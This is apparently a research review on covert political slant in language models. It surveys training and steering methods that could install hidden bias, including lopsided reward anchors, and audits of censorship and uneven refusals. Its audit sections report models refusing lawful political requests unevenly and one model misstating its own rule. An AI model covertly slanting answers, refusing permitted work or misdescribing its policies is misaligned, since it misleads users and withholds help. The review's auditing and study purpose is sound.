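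Even a model's choices in one setting don't always predict its choices in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers to one set of questions did not fully predict their behaviour in the final round of economic games. The mismatch was most consistent for preferences about the model's own payoff.

### The missing experiment

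No published experiment appears to have edited a model's utilities and then measured how the model frames its open answers. Mazeika and colleagues edited a model's utilities, but checked its free text only for which option it named. Phan and colleagues found that training a model to frame political topics evenly also moved its measured preferences towards valuing lives equally, but this doesn't establish that changing preferences would change framing.

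In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on about 100 answers to questions about its favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies changed their ratings of political causes, but in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction.

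Terry then asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. After giving gay marriage a 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, the southern copy sometimes wrote that marriage equality is a basic human right. A model's stated preference can evidently change while its explanation still expresses the old view. But the training was crude and often left the models incoherent, so a more careful edit might work better.

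*Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to directly setting how a model weighs values. A user chooses how much weight to give to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and to deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The method alters the network's internal states during generation to make the text match the chosen weights, and a scorer estimates how far the text leans towards each framework. This is the right kind of test for capture because it sets a weighting and examines the resulting prose, but it concerns moral dilemmas and does not involve fitted utilities.

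*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such edits are precise. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its output. In this study, vectors built for rival ethical frameworks were interchangeable. Vectors for an optimistic or pessimistic tone did push text towards the intended tone, but they were only 25–40% as selective as a written instruction. If politics works similarly, an installer may find it easier to change how warmly a model writes about a policy than which values it weighs.

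A direct test would not be especially difficult. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on forced choices that favour growth and another on choices that favour equality, then ask both copies open questions about policies absent from the training data. Judges who don't know which copy wrote which answer would record what each answer omits, what it puts first and how it words the facts. A third copy, trained on choices between kayaks and horses, would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the prose.

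The researcher should also check that the edit changed how the model weighs outcomes when it gives advice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues offer one way to do this, which is to ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out what weight on each outcome would best explain that decision. The researcher would need to score recommendations separately from the prose around them. If only the recommendations changed, someone installing an ideology could capture a model's advice by editing its preferences, but would have to train the emphasis and wording some other way.

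## Experiments that train or steer framing directly

Someone installing an ideology in a model could train its emphasis and wording directly, instead of editing its preferences and hoping that its emphasis and wording change too. The most detailed experiment with direct training, published by Phan and colleagues in May 2026, aimed to remove slant. Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for treating opposing political topics alike. The training changed how a model framed its answers and made it more willing to answer, which makes it relevant to both forms of capture.

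### Measuring uneven framing

Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques that can slant an answer while it still looks objective. They group the techniques into seven categories: information selection, framing and emphasis, linguistic manipulation, agency and causality, sourcing and authority, rhetorical deflection, and epistemic double standards. Some are old tricks of partisan journalism, such as burying an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph or reporting that an ally "noted" something while an opponent "claimed" it. Chatbot users may be more familiar with "weaponized nuance", which means calling a question complex only when the plain answer is unwelcome.

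Phan and colleagues chose 50 pairs of topics, such as Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association, and asked models to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each topic is. They used five wordings of the request and collected 1,000 pairs of answers per model, which an LLM judge scored on two measures.

For *sentiment consistency*, the judge compares the two answers in a pair and rates the difference in rhetoric as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A model with slight bias in every pair would score 50 percent. The judge also records which side the bias favours, but the headline score doesn't include this. For *helpfulness consistency*, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The name is a little misleading, because the score is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would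 score 50 percent, as would a model that partially helped both, so only a score near 100 percent guarantees equal treatment.

Neither measure is enough on its own. A model that hedges equally on both sides scores high for sentiment and low for helpfulness. Phan and colleagues expect the reverse from a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user suggests. That prediction is less certain, because the judge's instructions give full marks for symmetrical treatment, so a model that spun both sides equally hard might score well on both measures. On requests to argue a case, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5 percent for helpfulness and still had the highest sentiment score of any model, 71.0 percent.

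The tradeoff from hedging appears in practice. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompt on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

### Training towards a midpoint

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 500 prompts for each measure, with topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The helpfulness prompts were questions about how good or bad a particular position is. A judge graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward ranged from −4 for gibberish to 2 for a well-evidenced answer that took a position and addressed strong objections.

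The sentiment prompts simply ask the model to tell the user about a topic. Before training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, or *anchors*, for each topic. Its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing activist for one and a secret right-wing activist for the other, while appearing neutral and making no incorrect claims. During training, the judge places each new answer on a scale from 1, as slanted as the left anchor, to 5, as slanted as the right anchor, with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also grades the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward is

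*S* × *H*,

where *S* is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a somewhat slanted one and 1 for one as slanted as an anchor, and *H* is 0, 1 or 3 as the grade for substance rises.

| Slant of the answer | Little or no substance | Some substance, no real conclusion | Substance and a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as an anchor | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |

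Multiplying the two numbers prevents the easiest shortcut, which is to give an empty answer, because such an answer scores zero however balanced it is. A mildly slanted answer that reaches a conclusion even scores higher than a balanced answer that avoids one.

### What the training changed

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, the trained model outscored every leading model that Phan and colleagues tested in spring 2026.

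| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

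The comparison is somewhat biased toward the trained model because the sentiment judges used the same list of techniques in training and testing, and two of the five test wordings closely resemble the helpfulness prompts. But the sentiment score rose just as much, from 20.2 to 60.5 percent, on requests to argue a case, which the training prompts did not include. Three other judge models, from different companies, gave the trained model lower sentiment scores of 45.2 to 59.8 percent, though it still ranked first with each.

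The effects also spread to tests that look quite different from the training. On Anthropic's set of paired political requests, the score rose from 82 to 98 percent, compared with 90 or 91 percent for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Phan and colleagues then used the forced-choice method of Mazeika and colleagues to estimate how the model values different people's lives. Before training, its valuations of other racial groups typically differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of about 38. Training reduced this to about 3. For political orientations, measured against moderates, the factor fell from about 28 to 5. The change was smaller for religions and for public figures, and the model still gave a few polarising figures very low values.

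The model's policy preferences also shifted, from −8.1, near Joe Biden, to −5.0. Phan and colleagues measured this on an axis fitted to simulated politicians, which runs from −11.6 for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to 10.6 for Ted Cruz. Some of the shift could be due to the model's policy choices becoming less consistent, which would also pull it towards the centre.

At least in this model, rewarding even-handed prose changed forced choices between lives and between policies, although no training had targeted those choices.

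### The same method with a lopsided target

The sentiment training depends on where the midpoint between the anchors lies. Phan and colleagues warn that if the anchors are lopsided, the model will learn to treat slanted answers as balanced. For example, if the left anchor leans strongly left and the right anchor leans only mildly right, an answer halfway between them will lean left.

An installer could presumably do this on purpose, though Phan and colleagues trained only towards the midpoint. The installer could supply lopsided anchors, or move the highest value of *S* from position 3 on the scale to position 4. With the second change, a substantive answer that leaned somewhat right would earn 12 and a balanced one would earn 6. The rest of the training could stay the same, including the penalty for refusing, so the captured model would probably refuse less. Lopsided anchors would be harder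 to spot than a changed reward, because a developer could publish the reward function and truthfully say that it favours the midpoint.

However, someone who uses a judge model's rewards to install a slant might not control it very precisely. After training, the average pair of answers was still closer to slight bias than to no bias. The experiment also covered only one small model, American political topics and single questions. It is unknown whether a trained slant would stay subtle over a long conversation.

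An operator may not need to train a model to slant its answers. Phan and colleagues checked how well four models could write the anchors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, a judge found a clear difference in framing, without open advocacy, in 94 to 99 percent of pairs. For GPT-5.5, it found one in only 11.7 percent, and most pairs were hard to tell apart. These results show that a paragraph of instructions can get covertly slanted answers from some leading models, but not whether an ordinary reader would notice the slant, because the judge knew which side each answer was supposed to favour. For someone who wants to install a slant, the advantage of training is that the slant stays in the model when someone else runs it without those instructions.

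### Fine-tuning on partisan text

Earlier researchers used the simpler method of fine-tuning a model on answers from one political side. Phan and colleagues recount David Rozado's finding that light fine-tuning could move models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 project, PoliTune, which used 2,356 left-leaning and 2,825 right-leaning examples to give two copies of a model opposing preferences. Both projects showed that it is easy to change which side a model takes, but changing its emphasis while it still appears neutral is a more delicate task.

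Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, examined the side effects. They used about 6,000 questions on six topics, assembled by Chen and colleagues. Each question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both fairly subtle. For example, on whether courts treat black people unfairly, the left-leaning answer cites disparities in arrests and sentencing, while the right-leaning one grants that unfair treatment may occur but stresses judging each case individually.

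Researchers fine-tuned four small models on one topic at a time and used GPT-4o-mini to label new answers as left or right, giving a score from −1 to 1. Right-leaning training on crime typically shifted the scores of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the other topics by 0.85. Training it on any one of the other five topics typically shifted its scores outside that topic by 0.50 to 0.68.

These effects are large, but they don't necessarily mean strong slant, because the judge had to label every answer left or right. A model whose answers all went from faintly left to faintly right would move the full distance from −1 to 1, just like a model that switched from one party's slogans to the other's.

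Spillover helps an installer who wants to change a model's whole outlook, since training on one topic also shifts others, but it's a problem for one who wants to change a single issue discreetly, because auditors might notice the change elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues reduced spillover by freezing, during fine-tuning, the neurons whose activity differed most between left-leaning and right-leaning copies of the model on every topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, average spillover fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while the trained topic still shifted. Freezing random neurons did not reduce it. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as about 20 percent, which seems to refer to the 0.21 drop in the score, but the relative reduction is about a third.

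### Whether partisan content matters

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the idea that partisan text has a special effect. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on political text, such as news articles and conversations with voters, and on neutral text for the same kinds of task, such as film reviews and maths problems. They measured the effect with a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Neutral text produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons with the original models, and political text did so in 24.

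A count of significant shifts leaves out their size and direction, though, and these often differed. Political news articles moved Mistral-7B's economic score by 3.29 points, compared with 0.43 for film reviews. General conversations and political conversations moved Llama3-8B's social score in opposite directions. The content made some difference, but more political text didn't always produce a larger shift. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral-7B's economic score by 4.28 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.36.

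The training data probably explains why no partisan pattern appeared. Most of the political text didn't take a side. For example, the models learned to label news articles as left, right or centre, which gives them no reason to favour either party. The main exception was the set of conversations with voters, which had reduced support for the right among participants. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kamal and colleagues therefore did not test training on one side's answers.

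But the training data can't explain why science summaries would change a model's economic views, so the questionnaire is the more likely reason. Kamal and colleagues found that rewording its instructions also changed the scores, and they question whether such tests measure political bias in models at all. Terry's sports-team experiment likewise changed political ratings without a partisan pattern. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) points out that a forced choice rules out a balanced answer, so a model's apparent lean may partly come from the format.

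Zhang and colleagues also used the Political Compass statements, but let the models answer in prose. When they copied the activity of the general political neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model, its answers moved to the right. This suggests that one-sided training shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction when it can answer freely. A better test than comparing studies would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on a single party's answers and another on maths, then score each copy on both the questionnaire and open answers.

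### Steering a model while it writes

An operator can also change a model's internal activity as it generates text, without changing its weights. For *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam recorded the activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, then trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell the parties apart. At the 18th of the model's 32 layers, Republican and Democratic tweets differ by 1.94 standard deviations along the direction the classifier learned. This figure measures how well the direction separates the tweets, not the size of any effect on what the model writes.

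Tam then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it completed 150 political prompts. A push to the right made it call universal public health insurance "a nightmare for taxpayers", and a push to the left made it call the same policy more equitable and effective. It described Bernie Sanders as either a champion of the working class or the radical left, depending on the push. The model also attributed invented statements to real politicians and experts, even with the weakest push. Tam gives examples but no count or blind scoring, so it is unclear how often the method worked. It sometimes had the opposite effect. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a warning attributed to Barack Obama, and the rightward push produced an argument that enlargement would be constitutional.

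Most of these outputs are openly partisan, and a reader could check the false quotations. The side effects on ordinary questions are closer to a subtle shift. When asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a push to the left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa after a push to the right. Neither list mentions politics, so a user who saw only one would have little reason to suspect bias. Advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

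A single left–right direction may be too crude for precise steering. Hu and colleagues built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight small open-weight models. In the early layers of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for state authority, which they class as right-wing. In later layers the correlation fell to −0.17. Someone steering the model at an early layer to promote economic equality might therefore promote state authority as well.

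Their steering results are also individual examples, and suggest that the useful range of steering strengths is narrow. Without steering, Mistral-7B described inheritance as a matter of debate. Steering it rightward at strength 2 produced an outright endorsement ("a fantastic way to pass on assets"), and at 2.5 the text collapsed into repeated fragments. The answer at 1.5 was milder, but its grammar had already begun to break down. Responses on some topics, including healthcare, were hard to steer.

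In one test, steering the model to the right made its middle layers favour the word "negative" for taxes on the rich, but the last two layers replaced it with "subject". Hu and colleagues think "subject" was the start of a reply that the question is subjective and the model can't answer it. Trying to change framing may therefore produce a refusal.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Tam pushed the model along features narrower than the general partisan direction, including one associated with attacks on Joe Biden and one with progressive advocacy. Before this training, the first feature made the model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and the second made it call them "a moral imperative". After the training, the model described the programmes calmly and informatively in both cases. Tam concludes that the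 training disconnects partisan features from the output without removing them, so other interventions can still bring them out. The strength of the push may also matter, because these features moved the model only about an eighth as far along the partisan direction as a push of the same nominal strength along that direction itself.

The assistant's two descriptions differed, however. With the anti-Biden feature, it said the programmes aim for a workplace that "values and respects the differences of all employees". With the progressive feature, it said they address "historical and systemic barriers" that have held back marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle framing shift and counts both versions as non-partisan. For an installer, this may be the most interesting output in either study, because each version is a plausible account of what such programmes are for, and a reader would have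 to see both to notice the change. One pair of answers isn't enough to show that steering produces such shifts reliably. Scoring many steered answers for the techniques on Phan and colleagues' list would be a fairly easy way to find out.

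## Audits of released models for refusals, omissions and slant

Auditors study how released models behave by sending the same prompts to many of them at about the same time and comparing the replies. Training experiments, by contrast, can only show what someone could do to a model. Auditors have measured refusals in detail, omissions more roughly, and subtle shifts of emphasis hardly at all.

### Refusals in Chinese and American models

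Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

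When the prompts were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for instance that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But if these are percentages of all replies, including refusals, BaiChuan was completely inaccurate on about a fifth of the questions it answered.

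Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, such as one that denied any official record of Wei Jingsheng being a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a "clean space" and did not mention the Great Firewall. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse training data can also cause errors like this. Of these three answers, only the one about the internet resembles a framing shift.

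### Uneven refusals in widely used models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that several American models also refuse requests unevenly. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and made each request five times.

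On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The rates varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
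| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Local law can't explain the difference, so the model may treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

Although millions of people use these companies' models, it took a systematic study to establish the pattern, because users who are refused can't easily see that other requests are treated differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five for one criticising Donald Trump. Its refusal to write one about Turkey's president included the claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". A user would reasonably believe this, and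 would have to request a flyer about somebody else to discover that it was false.

The pattern is also hard to see because the same model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. An auditor needs about 70 requests of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of telling a refusal rate of 14 percent from one of 34 percent. Outsiders cannot easily pool their experiences either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who made a request sees the refusal. Many people use these models through other companies' apps and may not know which model they are using.

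The Board's figures don't describe those apps directly. Its researchers told every model to follow instructions exactly and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so a finished product might refuse more often. They also defined refusal broadly, counting a limerick that never criticizes its target as a refusal. All six companies have since released newer models.

### Replies that deflect

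Deflections are harder to count because they look like answers. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion article about pension reform. Each request has three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government, which are Chinese, from a foreign democracy or fictional.

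In English, four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in a fictional place. Kimi K2.6, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in Canada but referred the user to official channels when the request was set in Chinese cities. Four American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about the democracies.

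The Chinese models refused to help organise support for a government more often (54 percent) than they refused to help write an article opposing one (42 percent). This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors were more concerned with collective action than with criticism.

Liu and colleagues then put the requests to the Chinese models in Chinese. The difference in refusal rates between requests about China and those about the democracies fell from 62 to 18 percentage points. But hedged replies that gave only part of the requested help rose from 2 to about 22 percent of answers, concentrated in the requests about China, so the smaller difference should not be mistaken for leniency.

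| Language of the requests | Gap, counting refusals | Gap, counting refusals and hedged partial help |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62 points | Unchanged |
| Chinese | 18 points | 32 points |

Counting the hedged replies as non-compliance restores about a third of the lost difference. The rest may be because the models were more helpful in Chinese, or because of errors in the Chinese coding. That coding is preliminary and relies on two language models, whereas human coders have checked a sample of the main results.

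The recoding adds less than one might expect because Liu and colleagues had already counted replies that only refer the user to official channels as refusals. Other auditors would classify these replies differently.

| Reply | Pan and Xu | Oversight Board | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Long referral to official channels, with no apology | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
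| Hedged reply that gives part of the help | Not a refusal | Not a refusal, if it criticises the target | Non-compliance only after recoding |

A developer could therefore lower its score on Pan and Xu's measure by replacing apologies with long referrals, without helping anyone more.

### Facts left out

To look for omissions, Noels and colleagues prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. They covered 2,371 people in the six official languages of the United Nations and kept 156,486 replies. Only 3.3 percent were refusals, often about people from the model's home country. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about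 people from the United States and other developed countries.

A separate language model then recorded whether each description linked the person to international crimes, human rights or the UN's development goals, and whether it presented the link as praise or accusation. A point counted as expected if at least 80 percent of the models with a valid description included it. By this measure, GPT-4o left out an expected accusation of a crime for 9 percent of the relevant figures from developed countries outside the United States.

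Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it often left out information about them. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these omissions.

The evidence is thin, however. In the English replies about crimes, the models agreed on an expected point for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so a single person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. The three models with high omission rates, Wenxiaoyan, Claude and YandexGPT, also wrote short answers, so some of their omissions may be due to brevity.

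The 80 percent threshold can also hide an omission that only a few of the models share. When all 14 models give a valid description, at least 12 must mention a fact before it counts as expected. Three of the 14 are Chinese. If all three leave out the same accusation, at most 11 models (79 percent) can mention it, so the method records no omission. The method can detect an omission by one or two of the Chinese models, but not one by all three, which a common state policy would be likely to produce.

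### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can look for omissions without relying on other models. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this with DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have removed, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. They got an error message or a blank reply on 12 topics.

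For the others, they counted how many words from the topic appeared in the reasoning and how many appeared in the answer. The score is

(topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100.

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one, the score is 25. The score was zero on 72 topics, or 11 percent of the total. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Elizabeth II, scored zero.

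An answer that contains no words from its topic is hardly a subtle omission. Some of the 72 may even be ordinary refusals, because Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies as refusals, and a polite apology that didn't mention the topic would also score zero. Their refusal rate of 1.9 percent therefore doesn't contradict the 36 percent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek.

For their second comparison, they gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 would have given if nothing had intervened. They then compared the wording of this expected answer with that of the real one. On topics about specific events, "transparency" and "policy" were among the words that most often appeared only in the expected answer. On broader topics, the real answers more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common words in *People's Daily*, the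 Communist Party's newspaper.

Some of these differences may be unrelated to censorship. The missing words also included "objective" and "dimension", which sound like a model's planning notes for the answer. V3 may have repeated such notes because they were in its prompt, while R1's answer to the user did not need to include them.

The comparison also misses any slant that is already in the reasoning, because the expected answer will contain it too. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this happened with historical topics. About a quarter of these triggered censorship according to their first measure, yet the real answers stayed close to the expected ones. V3 might also add a slant, since the same company trained both models.

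Finally, both measures count words and ignore their order. In the rent-cap example, the reordered answer uses most of the same words as the full one, so the two would score as very similar. The method therefore can't detect a slant that comes only from putting the construction figures first.

### Slant in stated opinions

The Oversight Board also asked for opinions with a yes or no answer, such as whether to support a government or whether there are good reasons to protest against it. The models declined 41 percent of these questions for both restrictive and permissive places, so counting refusals would have shown no difference between the two groups. But the answers they gave favored some authorities more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them. DeepSeek-R1 sided with the Chinese authorities in 84 percent of its answers about them,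 and with the Turkish authorities in 2 percent of its answers about them.

Overall, the models were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive places, but also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and usually cited human rights concerns. Yet for each of the five restrictive countries, it sometimes said there were no good reasons to protest.

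The models' advice against protesting in restrictive places looks more like caution than loyalty to the government, since 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. The warning may be sensible for someone in Riyadh but is odd advice for a user in Australia, and it favours the government in both cases.

A one-word verdict is also much easier to notice than a change of emphasis. Phan and colleagues' comparison of leading models, with its list of slanting techniques, comes closer to measuring subtle framing, but it covers American controversies rather than state censorship.

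### Why the models differ

Audits of this kind can find a difference between models but can't establish its cause. Pan and Xu suspect the cause is Chinese regulation, which requires companies to restrict political content, and they tested some alternatives. They reasoned that if Chinese training text were the main cause, models would refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different business aims were the main cause, Chinese models should also refuse harmless questions, but the gap between the two countries' models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

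The test with less sensitive topics can't rule out censored training data. Pan and Xu checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about each of these topics, so a model that had merely learned from censored text should also answer questions about them. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a *Nature* study that found that such text does influence models.

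The cause of the American models' uneven refusals is just as unclear. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, writing as a member of the Oversight Board, says that inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Meta declined to comment on the Board's findings, and Osmonbekov got no reply from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

Comparisons by country also depend on which models an auditor picks. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese and four American models for help with harmful projects, both political ones, such as rigging an election, and nonpolitical ones. The Chinese models refused more of both, and the gap was 18 percentage points larger for political requests. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, that 18-point difference disappeared. The finding that Chinese models treat China differently is much firmer, because it comes from comparing each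 model with itself. A single round of tests also can't show whether developers are replacing refusals with reframing. To investigate that, Yang and colleagues compared model generations.

Most of the prompts concern subjects that auditors already knew to be sensitive. Pan and Xu, and Qiu and colleagues, started from records of what China had censored. Pan and Xu have also published their questions for reuse, so a developer could train a model to answer those questions well and leave its other answers slanted. Auditors who rely on such lists would also miss restrictions that nobody expects. Pan and Xu found one when DeepSeek refused to help a tourist plan a visit to Mutianyu, a stretch of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

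## How refusals and framing changed across model generations

If a developer is replacing refusals with slanted answers, later versions of its model should refuse less and slant more. Two studies looked for this pattern in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Both found more slant in newer versions and describe a shift from visible to invisible censorship. The evidence for more slant is fairly good, but the slant has hardly become subtler, because the newest answers are also the most openly propagandistic.

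### Scoring refusal and framing separately

Yang and colleagues audited nine small vision-language models, which can answer questions about images as well as text. Seven come from Chinese developers, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. The researchers collected 200 photographs on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, and listed the facts a faithful description of each should contain. Most prompts asked the model to describe a photograph. Others named a person or event without showing a picture, or showed an altered image such as a silhouette. Each model received every prompt three times in English and three times in Chinese, which produced 21,708 answers.

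Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored every answer. The figures below are from Opus unless stated otherwise. The judges scored refusal and state-aligned framing as separate yes-or-no questions, so an answer can count as both. For example, when Qwen3-VL-8B was given a photograph of a protest banner on Beijing's Sitong Bridge, it declined to answer, but it also called the slogans "illegal political propaganda" and urged citizens to report them.

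An answer counts as state-aligned if it consistently favours the official account and uses at least one of three strategies. *Endorsement* repeats official slogans or positions. *Substitution* replaces a sensitive subject with a harmless one, such as by calling a detention camp a vocational training centre. *Deflection* here means only whataboutism or false balance. Neutrally reporting that a court convicted someone of "inciting subversion" doesn't count as state-aligned. Accurate facts elsewhere in an answer don't make up for a slanted passage.

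Overall, 10.9 percent of answers were state-aligned and 4.1 percent were refusals. Three-quarters of the state-aligned answers used substitution, about half used endorsement, and 15 percent used deflection. Some used more than one.

### The effects of language, origin and subject

Chinese prompts produced state-aligned framing in 16.0 percent of answers, compared with 5.9 percent for English prompts. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, at 3.4 percent against 4.9 percent. Both judges found more framing in Chinese for all nine models. Even for the Meta and Mistral models, the combined rate rose from 1.6 to 6.4 percent, presumably because of their Chinese training data. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Chinese models refused less and hedged more when prompted in Chinese. A model of the same generation can therefore refuse less but censor more in other ways when the user switches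 language.

The seven Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for the two non-Chinese models. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the figures were 14.4 and 8.9 percent, so the ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.6. When each model counts as one observation, a comparison with only two non-Chinese models cannot reach the usual 5 percent significance level, however large the gap. There are 36 ways to pick two models out of nine, and a two-sided test counts the extreme result in either direction, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/36, or 0.056.

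Yang and colleagues also compared sensitive photographs, whose subjects the Chinese state has censored or suppressed, with less sensitive ones such as the standard portrait of Mao.

| Origin of the models | State-aligned framing, sensitive images | State-aligned framing, less sensitive images |
|---|---|---|
| China | 18.38% | 3.54% |
| Elsewhere | 5.92% | 0.37% |
| Gap | 12.46 points | 3.17 points |

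The gap is 9.28 points larger on sensitive images (calculated before rounding). Like Pan and Xu, Yang and colleagues take such a pattern as a sign that China's AI rules are the cause. Training data could be a cause here too, because official propaganda is concentrated on sensitive subjects.

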